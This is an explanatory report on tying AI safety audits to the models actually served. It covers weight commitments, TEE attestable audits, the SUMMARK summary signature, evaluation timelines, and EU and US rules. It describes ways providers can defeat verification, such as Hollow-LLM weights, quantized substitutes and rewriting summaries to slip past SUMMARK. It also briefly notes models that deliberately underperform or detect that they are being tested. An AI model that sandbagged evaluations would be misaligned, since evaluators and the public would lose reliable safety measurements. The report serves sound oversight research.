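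An honest provider can fail too. Song checked prompt-processing results for two types of operation in Qwen3-0.6B, and with PyTorch's default settings, the serving software exceeded the permitted error in three quarters of them. The provider has to choose settings that stay within its published error bounds. Song has tested those bounds on only a few kinds of NVIDIA GPU, so Google's and Amazon's accelerators would need their own tests.

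### What the commitment doesn't identify

Even a proof without these gaps would show only that the committed model produced the answer. Lim and Yong write that a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name". For an open-weight model, anyone can recompute Solberg's commitment from the public files.

The developer of a closed-weight model supplies the commitment, just as it supplies the expected hash for attestation, so it could commit to a 4-bit copy of the model. FlashProve-Next would make this harder for outsiders to notice because it hides the model's size, architecture and number format by design.

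A provider can still cheat after publishing its model's architecture. Song describes the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a provider fills a large architecture with weights that are mostly zero or follow a simple pattern. The model has the advertised number of weights but needs far less computation, and a proof that the committed weights produced the answer is still valid.

The commitment prevents anyone from secretly replacing the weights later, because new weights need a new identifier. But until someone with access to the weights examines them, only the developer's declaration links the first identifier to the model named on the price list.

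## Can a safety evaluation be tied to the model the public later uses?

Developers often give an outside evaluator access to a new model a few weeks before release. The evaluator publishes findings under the model's name, and the public then uses a service with the same name. The findings apply to that service only if it runs the model the evaluator tested. Ristea and Mavroudis write that evaluators need to confirm that the released model is the one they audited and to learn when that stops being true. Without stable identifiers, evaluators have to repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every interaction as possibly involving an uncertified system.

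Regulators faced this problem with Grok, xAI's chatbot. In late December 2025, news reports revealed that Grok could generate sexualized images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it is still unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed as a fix.

### What evaluators tested before release

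Evaluators usually test a checkpoint, a copy of the weights that the developer saved during training. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects testing dates from evaluators' reports and developers' system cards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, did three of the evaluations it covers.

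| Model | Evaluator | What it tested | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | a first checkpoint from July 10, four weeks before release | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Microsoft's AI Red Team | "multiple checkpoints" | several weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | a first checkpoint from November 4 | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | two pre-release checkpoints | 8 days |

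If a developer keeps training a model after the evaluator's last test, it releases weights that no outsider has examined. The change may be small, but the evaluator has to rely on the developer to say so.

The developer gives the evaluator access to an endpoint, the name of a checkpoint and whatever assurances it chooses to offer. The evaluator can check only how the endpoint behaves. Sato, who works at METR, listed the material missing from the public report on GPT-5, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and the details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist". Without that wording, readers can't see exactly what METR was promised. Sato says the omissions didn't affect METR's conclusions, and that a review of this kind was reasonable for a report not meant as formal oversight.

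METR depends on developers for access to their models. It takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic let it use their models for free, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. After a pilot assessment of several companies in early 2026, METR asked for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and the public in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A reader commenting on the report pointed to a footnote in which METR acknowledges that companies could have left the process silently at any time.

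An evaluator could partly close the gap with the Hamming test. During its weeks of access, it could collect answers to a set of private prompts, then send the same prompts to the public endpoint after release. A match would be good evidence against a large change, but a production prompt added at release could cause a mismatch even if the model were the same. Some of METR's evaluations avoid this gap. It tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 without the company's involvement, and the weights of both are public, so an evaluator can publish the hash of the exact files it tested.

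### Same weights, different service

Anthropic's recent models differ between evaluation and release in another way. Anthropic ran its automated alignment assessment on Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners, and found little misaligned behavior such as deception. It said in its launch announcement that the public Fable 5 would be similar, since both are "the same underlying model". According to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki, most evaluation results in the system card are also for Mythos 5 without Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic did much the same with the next version. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of that system card, describes the two as one model with classifiers added to Fable.

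Testing the version without safeguards makes sense for dangerous abilities, because a filter that blocks requests should make the public service less useful to an attacker. It is less reliable for other findings. A result for Mythos 5 doesn't describe the answers to flagged requests that fall back to Claude Opus 4.8. (Anthropic found a similar level of misaligned behavior in Opus 4.8.)

The hidden safeguard on requests about AI development caused a sharper mismatch. Anthropic judged the model to be well below its own engineers at AI research, and cited METR's external testing as consistent with that view. If METR tested the model without the safeguard, an outsider who repeated the tests on the original Fable 5 could have gotten lower scores, because the safeguard weakened that service's answers. The outsider could not have told whether METR had made a mistake or the public service was different.

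Customers also have only Anthropic's word that the two products share their weights. Matching attested hashes from both services would confirm it.

### Attaching the test result to the hash

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a way to tie a test result to the weights that earned it. The developer doesn't have to show the evaluator its weights, and the evaluator doesn't have to show the developer its test questions. A TEE receives both and runs the test:

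1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test code and the data.
2. A fresh TEE starts from a published software image and attests to its public key. The developer and the evaluator check the report, then encrypt their files so that only this TEE can read them.
3. The TEE hashes the files and runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area that prevents the test code or the model from interfering with the rest of the system. It outputs a single overall result, such as a score.
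4. The chip signs a record linking the hashes to the result, and the TEE publishes the record in a public log.
5. When the model goes into service, another TEE fetches the record and loads the developer's weights. If their hash differs from the one in the record, the TEE stops.
6. The customer sends an encrypted prompt and receives an answer with a signed proof.

If $h_W$ is the hash of the weights, $R$ the test result, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the answer, the two signed records are roughly

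$$A_{\text{audit}} = \mathrm{Sign}(h_W, h_{\text{code}}, h_{\text{data}}, R), \qquad A_{\text{answer}} = \mathrm{Sign}(h_W, x, y, R).$$

The customer's software checks both signatures and confirms that $h_W$ is the same in each.

A closed-weight model's hash is much more useful when it comes with a safety score that the developer couldn't alter. A customer can then know that an answer came from the file with that score, even without knowing whether the file is really "GPT-6 Astra". A developer that submitted an unusually well-behaved model for the audit would have to serve that model to customers too.

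The protocol also has an optional first stage for models that are too large for the TEE that runs the audit. A TEE converts the weights to lower precision and signs a record linking the two versions, as in property attestation. The evaluator can then test the lower-precision copy while customers use the original. The record proves that the copy was made from the original, but not that the two behave alike.

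In their prototype, Schnabl and colleagues tested a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B in one of Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. The copy scored 51.4% on MMLU, while the 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU scored 58.9%. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations that includes attempts to provoke harmful replies, the two gave toxic answers at nearly the same rate, 2.4% and 2.6%. The GPU version also had a different context size, so precision may not explain the whole difference on MMLU.

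Nitro Enclaves have no GPU, so the prototype was slow:

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Same number of cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave was about 110 times slower than the GPU and would have needed about 15 hours to produce 100,000 tokens. Schnabl and colleagues say it cost 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but by their own prices that figure is for ordinary processors without an enclave. With the enclave, the cost was about 48 times that of GPU inference.

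Most of this penalty came from the lack of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with confidential GPUs to cost as little as five times as much as ordinary inference, but noted that those GPUs couldn't yet work together on one model. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated attested workloads, including safety evaluations, as needing research and development, largely for the same reason. Both obstacles have since shrunk. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that confidential mode adds under 7% overhead for an 8-billion-weight Llama and almost nothing for a 70-billion-weight one. Asad and Grunseid's tests on four B200s showed that several GPUs can now share one model in confidential mode. A benchmark audit of a large model at full precision is therefore practical on current hardware.

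Aside from the hardware difficulty, the protocol works best for a fixed set of questions that yields one score. But METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5, and a red team changes its approach according to what the model does. A TEE could record such a session, but the conclusions would still depend on the evaluators' judgment.

The model could also behave differently during the test even if its weights stay the same. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that intentionally underperform in evaluations. Keeping the questions secret prevents the developer from training on them, but the model may still detect that it is being tested. The score also wouldn't account for a hidden prompt or filter that the developer added for the public service.

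The evaluator and the customer also have to trust the chip maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several makers, so that customers can choose which attestation to believe. But the weights and the test data would then be in several TEEs, and an attacker who broke any one of them could steal both.

### A secret signature in the reasoning summary

An evaluator can also prepare a model before release so that its later output can be checked without trusted hardware. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* describes one such system, SUMMARK. Many services hide a model's full reasoning and show the customer a short summary. SUMMARK makes each model favor certain words in that summary, in a pattern that only someone with the auditor's secret key can test.

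The developer first enrolls its models with the auditor. The auditor uses the key to derive a secret set of tokens for each model, about 30% of the vocabulary, with limited overlap between the sets. The auditor then trains a small adapter, a set of added weights that makes the model more likely to use its own tokens. The provider switches the adapter on only while the model writes the summary, so it shouldn't affect the answer. In tests, adding the signature barely changed scores on mathematics questions.

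To check a summary $s$ of $T$ tokens, the auditor counts the tokens from the set of the declared model $m$ and computes

$$Z_m(s) = \frac{C_m(s) - \mu_m(T)}{\sigma_m(T)},$$

where $C_m(s)$ is the count, and $\mu_m(T)$ and $\sigma_m(T)$ are the average and standard deviation for summaries set aside to calibrate the test. Suppose genuine summaries of 150 tokens contain 75 from the set on average, with a standard deviation of 6. A summary with only 48 would score −4.5, which would be strong evidence of another model.

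The researchers enrolled three Qwen models and a Llama model, each with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, and tried seven substitutions among them. The table gives the share of substituted summaries each method caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Subject of the summaries | SUMMARK, average | SUMMARK, worst pair | Best ordinary text classifier, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99.9% | 99.6% | 86.8% |
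| General questions | 97.5% | 87.4% | 54.4% |
| Programming | 100% | 100% | 74.9% |

SUMMARK also flagged at least 91.6% of summaries from 8-bit copies of the three larger models. Tests on ordinary answers usually miss such copies. An optional training step makes the signature more sensitive to precision. SUMMARK still worked poorly for the smallest model, catching 3.6% of 8-bit programming summaries and 11.3% of 8-bit mathematics summaries.

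A provider can weaken or fake the signature. Shuffling sentences or deleting words had almost no effect, but rewriting the summaries with a bilingual method reduced average detection on mathematics to 79%, and to 57.4% for the worst pair. For the most vulnerable pair, the test accepted 62.9% of summaries from a substitute model trained to imitate genuine ones.

The most serious limit is that the signature covers the summary but not the answer. A provider could have a cheap model write a 2,000-token answer, then have the enrolled model write a genuine 100-token summary of the reasoning. Every check would pass, although the enrolled model would have written only about 5% of the text. The researchers say their test can't certify the answer's origin if the provider generates the answer and the summary separately. Closing that gap requires something that ties the two together, such as server attestation.

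SUMMARK might also fail to detect that a developer kept training a model after its audit. It defines a model's identity as its family and size. If the developer enrolled one checkpoint and later released a further-trained version, the adapter would load on both because they have the same structure. The researchers tested changes of family, size and precision, so their results don't show whether the signature would reveal the extra training.

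### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model and assess its risks. Ansari finds that the threshold imposes no duties on inference, the use of a model after training. Rules for inference, Ansari adds, would have to address threats that include companies lying about which model they have deployed. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the Act assumes an audit remains informative until someone declares a change in the system. After an undeclared change, the audit would still look valid.

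Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, agree to give independent evaluators free access to certain versions of their models with systemic risk. These are the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, with an exception for models comparable to ones already judged safe. Developers can provide this access through an API, but an evaluator with only API access can't confirm that it has received the versions the code specifies.

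California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, developers must also disclose and justify any "substantial modification". This is the closest SB 53 comes to a rule about model versions, but the developer is the first to judge whether a change is substantial, and it might not count a switch to 4-bit weights or a new hidden prompt. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, requires an independent audit.

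From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, the auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work and report on whether the developer substantially complied with the law's requirements for its safety framework. The audit covers the developer's conduct, so the identity of the served model matters mainly if the developer makes a promise about it in the framework. For example, if the developer promised to test the exact weights it releases, the auditor would have a reason to ask for the hashes of the tested and released weight files.

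The developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" of the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, but the law gives no state body an explicit right to see it (DLA Piper, 2026).

In September 2026, California passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate who may audit AI systems for compliance with state law but don't require developers to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Each audit report must state its scope, and an auditor could record the hash of the model it examined there. Governor Gavin Newsom then issued an order that contemplates placing state-recognized auditors inside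 AI companies.

Auditors on site could check much more than auditors with only API access. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that one of its researchers worked for weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Someone with similar access could compare the weights that production servers load with the weights an evaluator tested, but METR's researcher was not assigned to do this.

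In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release. Nolan (2026) reported in August, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, that the government had not published its rules. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone compares the examined model with the released one.

In the White House accord of September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI promised to work with outside auditors. The auditor is to assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (accord text quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the agreement names no common auditor and no single testing method.

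The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that no date is set for the auditors to finish. The accord also covers few of the parties involved. An independent host that serves a 4-bit copy of an audited open-weight model, for example, has made no pledge. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that far more companies deploy advanced models than train them, and that it is unclear whether the deployers will adopt the accord's terms.

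The accord doesn't require anyone to show that the audited and deployed models are the same, but its signers could add that requirement to their January standards. Each company could record the hash of every checkpoint it gives an evaluator and of every file its production servers load, and let the auditor compare the two lists without publishing either. The auditor would have to trust the company's records unless the servers also attested to what they had loaded.
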